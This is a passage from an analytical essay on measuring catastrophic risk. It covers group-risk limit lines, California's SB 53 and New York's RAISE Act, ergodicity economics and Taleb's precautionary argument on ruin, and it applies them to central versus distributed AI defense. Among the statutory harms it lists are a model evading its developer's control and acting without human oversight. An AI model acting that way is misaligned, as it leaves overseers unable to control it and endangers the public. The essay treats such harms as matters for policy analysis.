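The Dutch platform's note describes group risk as a measure of social disruption. Similarly, HSE's guidance on *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes the principle that safety decisions should reflect the risk of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". These concerns are a good reason to give large accidents extra weight, but they don't answer Evans and Verlander's objection, because expected disutility can include the same weight without the inconsistencies.

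The better defense is that a line can be useful without being binding. Under the 2004 decree, a Dutch authority had to explain why it accepted a risk and ask the regional fire service for advice. A plan that went above the line needed a closer look, and an official could check for this without first deciding how much worse 1,000 deaths are than 100. The slope of the line assumes an answer to that question, but the official doesn't have to invent a new one for each plant. When the line only prompts a closer look, an odd result does little harm. The line is much more dangerous if plans below it are approved automatically.

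### Catastrophic risk in the AI statutes

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which a model does one of three things:

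- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, now uses the same definition, with a threshold of "more than fifty people" or more than $1 billion in damage, and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The original act used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments replaced that term and specified a single incident, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*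 (2026). They take effect on 1 January 2027. California's bill also started with a higher threshold, of more than 100 people, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis.

The single-incident rule leaves out many bounded failures, even when their total is large. Suppose a model that nobody is supervising commits 100 unrelated thefts of $20 million each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each theft is far below the threshold. One theft of $1.1 billion would count, although it does about half as much damage.

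Much then depends on what counts as one incident, and neither statute defines the word. If malicious software shuts down 60 hospitals and one patient dies in each, a prosecutor could call it one cyberattack with 60 deaths, while the developer's lawyers could call it 60 incidents with one death each. Like the owner of the two tanks, the developer would benefit from having the harm counted in smaller parts.

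The statutes also cover some smaller failures. Developers must report even a single death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. They have 15 days to do so in California and 72 hours in New York. But if someone used a model's advice to make a chemical weapon that killed ten people, the deaths would result from neither theft nor loss of control, and the developer would probably not have to report them.

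Lawful activity of the federal government is also exempt. If the US government ran a central AI project, its most serious risks might fall outside both definitions, even if they threatened far more than 50 people.

### A threshold without a probability

The two statutes would give a number of deaths (N) for an FN-graph but no frequency (F). They cover risks that are "foreseeable and material" but don't specify what probability makes a risk material. Neither sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop.

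In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed filling this gap. A risk threshold directly specifies how much risk is too much. It might limit how far a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds.

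California's law requires only the second kind. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developers choose these thresholds themselves, so a company can comply in 2026 without stating what chance of killing more than 50 people it considers acceptable.

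New York's act will have a similar requirement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that breaks its own framework also faces these penalties. Companies may therefore write vague frameworks, since a precise limit is easier to break. A regulator could remove that incentive by setting the same limit for every company, but would need better estimates of rare disasters than anyone has now.

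### What a limit would mean for the worked comparison

In the worked comparison, distributed defense has ten incidents a year, each with a loss of 0.05 units, while central control has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing all 100 units. Suppose a regulator accepts the ten incidents and draws a limit line from that point. Losing everything is 2,000 times worse than one incident, so with a slope of 1 it must be 2,000 times rarer, which allows a chance of 1 in 200 a year. The risk under central control is one-fifth of that limit. With the Dutch slope of 2, losing everything must be 4 million times rarer, or 1 in 400,000 a year, and the risk under central control is 400 times the limit.

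Expected harm and variance gave the same factors of five and 400 because F × N is an accident's contribution to expected harm, and F × N² is almost exactly its contribution to the variance. A regulator who chooses the slope of the line is therefore choosing between these two measures, perhaps without noticing.

If distributed defense also has a common-cause failure with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, it exceeds the steeper line too, by a factor of 80. Both arrangements are then over the line, so the regulator can't use it alone to choose between them. If each routine incident kills fewer than 50 people, central control is five times over the British limit, while distributed defense is exactly at it and just passes. But that limit is the same for an accident that kills 50 people and one that ends civilization, so passing it would not be very reassuring.

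Suppose the 100 units are worth $100 trillion. Each incident under distributed defense then costs $50 billion and counts as catastrophic under the statutory definition. But if the same yearly loss came from 1,000 incidents of $500 million each, and none killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, none would count. Only the failure of central control would still meet the threshold, even though central control has one-fifth of the expected harm.

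A limit for each developer could have the opposite bias. If 100 developers each had a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of causing ruin, all of them would pass a limit of 1 in 5,000, while a central body with a chance of 1 in 1,000 would fail it. Yet if their risks are independent, the 100 developers together would have a chance of about 1 in 500 a year, twice that of the central body. Over a century, their probability of ruin would be 18%, against 9.5% under central control. To treat the two arrangements equally, a regulator would have to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the developers, so each developer's share would shrink as more entered the field.

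## The repeated coin toss and the ergodicity argument

Expected harm, variance and the regulators' limit lines all apply to one year at a time, as if everything lost in one year were restored by the next. If nobody repairs the damage, each loss leaves less to build on. The physicist Ole Peters argues that averaging over possible outcomes can then be seriously misleading, and he has built a criticism of mainstream economics, called ergodicity economics, around a simple coin toss. If he is right, expected harm may be the wrong measure for a civilization, which has only one history.

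### A bet that is good only on average

Suppose a player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin. Heads raises their wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The possible results, $150 and $60, average $105, so the expected growth factor is 1.05 per round. That looks like a good bet, so the player decides to repeat it many times, staking everything each time.

After two rounds, the player has $225 with probability 1/4, $90 with probability 1/2 and $36 with probability 1/4. The average is $110.25, which is 5% growth a round, but the player has a 3/4 chance of having lost money. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Heads and tails come up about equally often in the long run, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95.

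After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. More than half of the expected wealth comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who throws 71 or more heads and ends up with at least $117 million. In *Ergodicity economics a primer*, Collins simulated 10,000 players and plotted the first 20. Only two of those 20 came out ahead, and the richest had less than $1,000.

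The trouble arises because each toss in Peters's gamble multiplies the player's wealth, so a player who falls from $100 to $60 wins only $30 on the next head. If heads always paid $50 and tails always cost $40, the player would gain an average of $5 a round and would almost certainly be ahead after enough rounds.

### Two kinds of average

A thousand people who each roll a die once will average about 3.5, and so will one person who rolls it a thousand times. The number on the die is ergodic. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) defines a quantity as ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and the average of a single long record converges to that value with probability one. Mathematicians use a more general definition, under which a system is ergodic if it doesn't split into separate regions that it never leaves. *Why machines will still not rule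 the world* (2026) gives the general definition and uses Peters's gamble in an argument about the limits of AI.

Wealth in the coin toss is not ergodic. Averaged over a very large number of players, it grows by 5% a round, but any one player who keeps going will almost certainly see it shrink by about 5% a round. The average over players is correct, but rare winners hold most of the money, and a single player can't draw on their winnings.

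Players could get such a claim by agreeing to share. Suppose two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round. Their typical loss falls from about 5% a round to 0.2%. With three players and the same coins, the pool typically grows by 1.6% a round. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that expected values can matter to a large group that shares its resources in this way.

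Sharing works only if the coins are independent. If one toss decided the result for all three players, splitting the money would change nothing. Likewise, a common-cause failure under distributed defense would leave no unharmed region to help the others recover.

### Maximizing growth instead

Peters and Gell-Mann propose that a rational person should maximize the time-average growth rate, the rate at which a single quantity grows in the long run. When gains and losses multiply, one finds it by taking the natural logarithm of each possible factor and averaging. With r₁, r₂ and so on for the factors and p₁, p₂ and so on for their probabilities,

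Growth rate = p₁ ln r₁ + p₂ ln r₂ + … + pₙ ln rₙ

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Over many rounds, the average of these logarithms settles down as the average of many die rolls does. For the coin toss, the growth rate is half of ln 1.5 plus half of ln 0.6, or −0.053, which corresponds to the factor of 0.95.

The same formula can be used to calculate how much to bet. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round gains 12.5% on heads and loses 10% on tails. Their wealth then typically grows by about 0.6% a round, the highest rate this coin allows. Staking half gives a growth rate of zero, because 1.25 × 0.8 is 1, and staking more than half makes it negative. The rule of choosing the stake with the highest growth rate is called the Kelly criterion and dates from 1956.

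Expected utility theory can give the same advice. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in the 18th century that each extra dollar matters less to a richer person, and he modeled this with the logarithm of wealth. Collins calculates that, with logarithmic utility, keeping $100 has a utility of 4.61 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 4.55, so the player refuses. When gains and losses multiply, maximizing growth is equivalent to maximizing expected logarithmic utility. When they add, maximizing growth matches linear utility, which counts every dollar equally.

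The two theories still explain the logarithm differently. Bernoulli thought it described how people value money, while Peters and Gell-Mann think it describes how money grows. On Peters and Gell-Mann's view, a person should become more cautious when gains and losses start to compound, even if the person's tastes haven't changed.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) extended the match to many other ways in which wealth can change. It also showed that maximizing expected utility with almost any smooth utility function maximizes growth under some pattern of gains and losses. This makes the theory more general, but growth maximization therefore gives little guidance unless one knows how gains and losses build up. An investor may know that, but nobody knows how the damage that AI could do to a civilization would build up.

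### Do people bet this way?

Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested the prediction about caution in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). They planned to study 20 people in Copenhagen but analyzed data from 18, because one person fell asleep and another didn't learn the task.

Each participant came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. Lying in a brain scanner, they watched abstract images that changed their wealth. On the additive day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor between about a half and about two. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each a 50-50 chance between two of the images. The outcomes stayed hidden until the end of the day, when ten of the chosen gambles were drawn at random and applied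 to the participant's money.

In a preprint of the study, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) summarized each person's caution as a single number, with 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. Growth maximization predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15. Every participant was closer to the predicted values than to being equally cautious on both days.

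A simpler test gave weaker support. Linear and logarithmic utility favored different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those choices, participants picked the gamble favored by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day. On the additive day, they should have preferred the gamble favored by linear utility, but they split almost evenly.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, criticized an early version of the study. Participants received only the final payout, so a proper test of expected utility theory would look at how all their choices together affected it, but the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one. Compounding is also harder to calculate than addition, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Because the experimenters ruled out final payouts below zero or above 4,000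 kroner, the money never followed a purely additive or multiplicative process.

In an experiment by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, 2022), participants were more cautious when gains and losses multiplied, but only if they had to decide quickly.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger study, with 58 participants. Peters was one of the researchers. This time participants could always see their wealth, and each choice changed it immediately. The team registered its analysis in advance and planned to stop once it had at least 50 participants and the data favored one theory by ten to one. The data came to favor growth maximization by that ratio.

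The new design addresses several of the earlier complaints, and the effect now looks much more solid. But the payout still depended only on final wealth, so part of the objection from Doctor and colleagues seems to apply. Skjold and colleagues also tested one version of expected utility theory, which assumes that a person has the same utility function in every setting. Many economists gave up that assumption long ago. Participants earned about $75 on average from their choices, and how people bet such sums is weak evidence for how a government should protect a civilization.

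### The dispute with economists

Doctor and colleagues also reject the theory behind the experiment. Peters claims that economists implicitly assume that wealth or utility is ergodic. Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory assumes nothing about time. It weighs the possible results of a choice, even one that will never be repeated, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average. A Tinbergen Institute news item, *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), describes Peters's work as based on "elementary misunderstandings".

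Peters still argues, with Adamou, that an expected value is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen, so it need not matter to the person choosing. Doctor and colleagues have the better argument. The standard arguments for expected utility don't depend on repetition or copies of the player. A person with linear utility who accepts the coin toss a hundred times may understand that they will probably end up with almost nothing, and still think the tiny chance of an enormous fortune is worth it. Few people have such preferences, but having them isn't a mathematical error.

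Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which maximizing growth leads to an absurd choice. A person has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Each round, process B multiplies their wealth by ten with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000, and otherwise divides it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. The person has a greater than 99.9% chance of ending process B with $10 million. Maximizing growth still favors process A, because the logarithm of B's rare loss is negative and large enough to outweigh the likely gains.

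Peters and Adamou define their criterion over a long enough time, so three rounds are arguably too few to test it. Over 100,000 rounds, process B would suffer about ten of these disasters and end up far below process A. But the criterion doesn't help someone who faces only three rounds.

Toda (2024), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, argues that the theory makes almost no testable predictions. For an investor who divides money between a risky fund and a safe one, maximizing growth means putting this share in the risky fund:

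Risky share = (expected return − safe return) ÷ volatility²

Expected utility theory, in its most common form, divides this share by the investor's risk aversion. With an expected return of 6%, a safe return of 2% and a volatility of 20%, an investor who maximizes growth puts everything in the risky fund, as does an investor with a risk aversion of 1. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 puts in half. Toda describes a person who earns, saves and spends in youth, middle age and retirement. Economists can work out a plan for that person using standard theory, but Toda doubts that they can do so using ergodicity economics.

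Peters and Adamou reply that their theory is falsifiable because it predicts that a person's apparent utility function will change when the way wealth grows changes. The experiments tested that prediction, and Toda accepts that the prediction about investors is testable, so "pseudoscience" is too strong. His question about saving is harder to answer. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to game theory by giving players some starting capital and treating each game as one decision in a possibly endless sequence. But people also want money to spend along the way, and a growth rate doesn't show how much they should spend at 30 or at 70.

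Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification". They think no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Peters and ten colleagues, in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), read Ford and Kay as saying that ergodicity economics works only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They answered that uncertainty is large in the situations the theory covers.

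This reply is right that the outcome is uncertain, since one player in seven is still ahead after 100 rounds of the coin toss. But that uncertainty strengthens Ford and Kay's point about psychology. People can reasonably differ over whether a 14% chance of coming out ahead is worth a probable loss, and the growth rate can't resolve that disagreement.

### Growth in the worked comparison

To apply the growth rate to the worked comparison, suppose that the defenders no longer repair the damage, so that society loses 0.5% of what it has left every year. This assumption is much less favorable to distributed defense. After a century, 61% of the original would remain.

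The growth rate under distributed defense is then ln 0.995, or −0.0050. Central control loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so its growth rate is 0.001 times the logarithm of the share that survives a failure. If nothing survives, that logarithm is minus infinity. The last column of the table adds a common-cause failure that destroys the same share as a central failure but has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

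| Share destroyed in the worst failure | Central control | Distributed defense | Distributed defense with common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.0046 | −0.0050 | −0.0059 |
| 99.9% | −0.0069 | −0.0050 | −0.0064 |
| 99.99% | −0.0092 | −0.0050 | −0.0069 |
| 100% | minus infinity | −0.0050 | minus infinity |

Without a common-cause failure, central control does better than distributed defense if its failure destroys 99% of everything, and worse if it destroys 99.9%. The two are equal when about one part in 150 survives. Expected harm under central control barely changes between the 99% and 99.9% cases, rising only from 0.099 to 0.0999 units a year.

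The growth rate is so sensitive here because it in effect scores a disaster by how long recovery takes. If survivors grow their economy by 2% a year, they need about 230 years to recover from a 99% loss and about 350 years from a 99.9% loss. If nothing survives, there is no recovery. Scoring disasters this way makes some sense, but the ranking then depends on whether 1% or 0.1% would survive the failure of a central AI project, and nobody can estimate that.

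If both arrangements can lose everything, the growth rate can't rank them, because it is minus infinity whether the chance of total loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. Someone who followed the formula strictly would accept a certain loss of 99.99% every year to avoid that 1 in a trillion chance. It would be sensible to prefer the arrangement with the lower chance of ruin, but that replaces the growth rate with the probability of ruin.

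The length of the period also matters, as it did for Doctor and colleagues' three rounds. Suppose a central failure destroys 99.9% of everything, so that distributed defense has the better growth rate. Central control still has a better than even chance of avoiding any failure for 692 years, and by then the unrepaired losses under distributed defense would have destroyed about 97% of everything. For most of that time, a person who cared about the typical outcome would choose central control. The possibility of a rare disaster pulls central control's average below its typical outcome, whereas a few huge winners pull the coin toss's average above its typical outcome. An appeal to the typical outcome therefore favors the arrangement that fails rarely but catastrophically.

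All of this assumes that the defenders never repair any damage. If they fully repair each year's damage, as in the original comparison, distributed defense without a common-cause failure has a growth rate of zero and beats central control at every level of destruction in the table. An AI policy that speeds up repair could therefore matter more than the choice between averaging over outcomes and averaging over time.

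### One civilization and no copies

Peters is right that there is only one civilization. A village that loses its harvest may get help from its neighbors, and an insurer can cover a thousand houses because only a few will burn in any year, but there is no one outside humanity to share its losses. The long-run argument for expected utility is a good reason to use averages for ordinary incidents, which happen about ten times a year, but a weak reason to use them for an event that can happen only once.

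The argument from basic principles of rational preference doesn't depend on repetition. An economist who accepts it can still give great weight to ruin by choosing a suitable utility function, such as the logarithm, which gives exactly the numbers in the table. But the economist can also limit the penalty for total loss, for example by scoring it as if one-millionth of everything remained. Central control then scores −0.0138 and distributed defense with the common-cause failure scores −0.0078, so the two can be ranked again.

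Peters and Gell-Mann wrote that they found no good reason to require limits on utility. The possibility of extinction is a good reason for a lower limit, because without one every arrangement that could end in extinction gets the same score. Setting that limit requires much the same judgment as deciding how much the lost future is worth.

Ford raised a related problem on the Effective Altruism Forum when another user wanted to apply ergodicity economics to ethical decisions. He saw the appeal of avoiding the paradoxes of expected value, but he thought the user still lacked a positive reason to maximize growth. An investor has such a reason, since more growth means more money later. It is less clear why a government that cares about how people live should maximize the growth rate of everything that could be lost.

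Peters and Gell-Mann also say that they didn't develop their method for a gamble that a person takes only once, such as a coin toss after which the player drops dead. Human extinction would be very close to that case. The growth rate is better suited to damage that people survive but never fully repair. For extinction, one has to ask how likely it is in any one year and how that chance adds up when people keep taking the risk.

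## The ruin argument against genetically modified crops

A risk of ruin that looks negligible in any one year becomes large if people take it for enough years. In 2014 Nassim Taleb, a risk scholar known for his work on rare, unforeseen events, and four colleagues used this fact to argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops. They presented the argument as a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before science has proved it exists.

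The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a well-known example of each. The weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form, in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

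### Local harm and systemic ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept the strong form of the precautionary principle, but only for systemic ruin, which spreads through a whole connected system and cannot be reversed, as when a species dies out. If an action might cause such ruin, they would forbid the action until its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe, because evidence of harm would arrive too late to help. When harm stays local, they think governments should weigh costs and benefits in the usual way, because past data are a fair guide and a mistake has limited consequences.

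Taleb and colleagues put modified crops in this class because the plants can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. By 2014, modified crops made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. Corn goes into syrup, oil and starch for processed foods, so a hidden health effect would reach nearly everyone who eats them. Farmers also plant single varieties over large areas, and Taleb and colleagues cite the Irish potato famine as an example of what can happen when one disease attacks such a crop. They trust traditional breeding more because its changes are gradual and harmful variants die out locally before they can spread.

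Taleb and colleagues leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the risks at length and the damage from a single plant is far from global. The precautionary principle would apply only if nuclear power were used so widely that the danger was no longer local. Taleb disclosed that an association of American nuclear operators had paid him for lecturing on risk in 2011. He and his colleagues also exempt vaccination, and antibiotics used on a limited scale.

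Supporters of modified crops reply that they could reduce hunger. Taleb and colleagues compare this to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and note that the United States was turning more than 40% of its corn into ethanol.

### Could a crop cause ruin?

Critics of the paper mostly deny that crops belong in the dangerous class. In the Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia's summary of the feared disaster, genes from a modified crop move into other crops and make them so desirable that farmers plant them all over the world, then a new disease wipes them out and humanity starves. The lab objects that this ignores biological constraints. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) rejects the category of "genetically modified organisms" and points out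 that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues explain on their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, that they use "genetically modified" for organisms into which someone has transferred a gene, and that they consider these much riskier than conventionally bred ones. When the reviewer Trevor Charles raised biological questions, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) answered in *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* that they had not done a statistical analysis, which would depend on biological experiments. Their paper makes the same point by saying that to understand a long series of roulette bets, one asks a probabilist, not the carpenter who made the wheel.

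The analogy works only if the wheel is known to be fair. A probabilist can calculate the odds on a fair wheel, but someone has to inspect the wheel to find out whether it is fair. Similarly, probability theory can show what follows if a crop has some chance of causing ruin, but biology is needed to establish whether that chance exists and roughly how large it is.

Modified crops have not caused a global disaster in the 12 years since the paper appeared. Daily Maverick's *Why Nassim Taleb’s anti-GMO position is nonsense* (2019), an opinion column, calls them beneficial and safe. A book that Taleb and colleagues criticize reported in 2013 that the World Health Organization had never found evidence of ill effects. A good record is evidence against common, moderate harms, but it is only weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. Even if the crops had a 10% chance of causing ruin each year, there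 would still be a 28% chance of getting through 12 years without it. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without ruin.

Taleb and colleagues are right that a clean record doesn't prove safety. But conventional crops don't have a 30,000-year record either, and the worldwide trade that now spreads them is much younger than farming. If we can call those crops safe, it must be because we understand how plants grow and spread, and that kind of evidence can count in favor of modified crops too.

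### How small risks add up

The general argument about ruin doesn't depend on crops. It uses the same formula as the worked comparison, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the chance of ruin from one exposure to a danger and n is the number of independent exposures. If p is 1 in 10,000, the probability of ruin is 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues observe that anyone who finds the first exposure reasonable will find the next one reasonable too. They conclude that we should treat every genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

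It is a mistake to judge each small risk of ruin in isolation. Stefánsson describes a regulator who approves chemicals one at a time and ignores each risk because it is trivial, although the combined risk may not be. The natural remedy is to limit the total risk. A society willing to accept a 1% chance of ruin overall could take about a hundred risks of 1 in 10,000, and would then have to stop. This rule is strict, but much less strict than treating the first of those risks as if it made ruin certain.

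Ruin also becomes certain only if the risks keep coming and don't shrink too fast. When p is small, the chance of surviving one year, 1 − p, is almost exactly e⁻ᵖ, and multiplying such terms adds their exponents. So if s is the sum of all the yearly risks,

Probability of ruin ≈ 1 − e⁻ˢ

The probability of ruin approaches 100% only if s, the sum of the yearly risks, grows without limit. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, s is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which never exceeds 2%. People who faced this danger forever would have a 98% chance of never being ruined by it.

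| Yearly risk of ruin, starting at 1% | Ruin within a century | Ruin eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | certain |
| Halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Halves every year until it reaches 1 in 10,000, then stays there | 2.9% | certain |
| Falls to a half of 1% in year 2, a third in year 3, a quarter in year 4 and so on | 5.1% | certain |

In the last row, ruin is eventually certain because the yearly risks add up to infinity, but they do so slowly that the probability of ruin is only about 13% after a million years. That eventual certainty is no reason for alarm. In the third row, ruin is certain only because the risk stops falling, and people would have about 7,000 years before ruin became more likely than not, which should be long enough to find a way to reduce the risk further.

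The sum of the risks also matters in the worked comparison, because an arrangement doesn't have to be permanent. Central control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each year, so 20 years of it carry a 2% risk, the same as a century of distributed defense with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of common-cause failure. If central control really ends after 20 years, its total risk is therefore 2% rather than the 9.5% it would reach over a full century.

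If distributed defense replaces central control for the other 80 years, however, the total risk for the century is 3.5%, which is worse than having distributed defense from the start. Suppose, though, that the defenses need those 20 years to get ready, and that relying on them sooner would mean a 1 in 400 chance of ruin each year. Distributed defense from the start would then carry a 6.4% risk over the century, and starting with central control would be clearly better. The two options break even if the early risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the same as under central control. This calculation assumes that the central body gives up its power on time and that the defenders use the 20 years to prepare.

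### The trouble with an infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues also argue that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any probability of extinction above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, which no finite benefit can offset.

This would make it impossible to choose between central control and distributed defense whenever both could end in ruin. The expected harm is 0.001 times infinity under central control and 0.0002 times infinity under distributed defense, so they tie, even though ruin is five times as likely under central control. The growth rate failed to rank them for the same reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule without infinities, formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson, that removes every option with any chance of an outcome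 below a chosen level. But here it would remove both arrangements.

The claim that ruin does infinite harm is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is inevitable. If the chance of ruin is p in every year, humanity will last 1/p years on average. With p at 1 in 10,000, extinction today would take away an average of 10,000 years of future life, an enormous but finite loss. For the expected loss of time to be infinite, the yearly risk has to fall, and if it falls fast enough, ruin is no longer inevitable. Stefánsson also cites the philosopher John Broome, who doubts that harm can be unlimited because humans are a finite species on a finite planet.

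Taleb and colleagues don't consistently treat ruin as an infinite loss either. They see little to worry about in a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, and they treat ordinary natural variation as having practically no chance of ending life on Earth. These judgments are sensible, but they require the loss from ruin to be finite, like the very large L in the worked comparison. A large L gives nearly the same ranking as the probability of ruin, and it still lets people ignore a chance of 10⁻³⁰.

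### When doing nothing is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle on other grounds. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that it gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. Modified crops might harm health or the environment, but banning them might also lead to deaths, for example by keeping "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A, from malnourished people. A ban on nuclear power could lead a country to burn more coal. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They notice losses from a new technology more than the benefits they would miss without it, and they tend to believe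 that nature is benign.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin, and that nature doesn't have to be benign for its long record of survival to count as evidence. The first point answers many of Sunstein's examples. A bad drug can kill thousands of people, and so can a delay in approving a good one, but neither threatens humanity, so a principle that applies only to ruin doesn't cover them.

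The reply fails when there is a chance of ruin on both sides. Suppose a new technology has a one-time 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, but would permanently remove a different danger that has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing ruin each year. After about a century the technology will have prevented as much risk as it created, and from then on it makes survival more likely. A rule based only on the new risk would forbid it. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), a blog post, quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism" because it means avoiding everything not known to be safe. The charge applies to Taleb and colleagues in a case like this one, but it is unfair to them in most cases, since they want people to experiment freely where mistakes stay local.

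Sunstein later proposed narrower principles of his own. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that when harm can't be undone and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would be such an option, because the chips would have to be in place before anyone knew whether they were needed.

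*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports special precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Another is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. The principle also rests on the difference between risks with known probabilities and dangers whose probabilities nobody knows. The first two reasons are compatible with scoring by expected harm. They support calculating expected harm properly and acting on the result, which is much less demanding than avoiding ruin whatever the sacrifice.

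### Rules that can still choose

Philosophers have tried to rescue a stronger principle by stating when it applies. Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner would therefore use it only under four conditions:

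- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence
- the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions, but the second is doubtful, since many people care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine or economic growth. If a common-cause failure is not a realistic threat, maximin favors distributed defense, which loses only a few units in its worst year, while central control loses all 100. If such a failure is realistic, the worst case is the same for both and maximin favors neither. The choice therefore depends on what counts as realistic, which is what supporters of the two arrangements disagree about most.

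Daniel Steel's version handles Sunstein's objection better. Steel requires a precautionary rule to be consistent, meaning that it must not also recommend against the precaution it calls for. The rule must also be efficient, meaning that people choose the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test. To find such a rule, people first set a safety target, then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule doesn't contradict itself.

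If any imaginable route to ruin counts as evidence, a rule of avoiding ruin excludes both central control and distributed defense, so that standard of evidence is too low. A higher standard might require a specific mechanism that has already caused failures in similar systems. If only one arrangement has such a mechanism, someone applying the rule would choose the other. If both do, they would still have to compare how likely the failures are.

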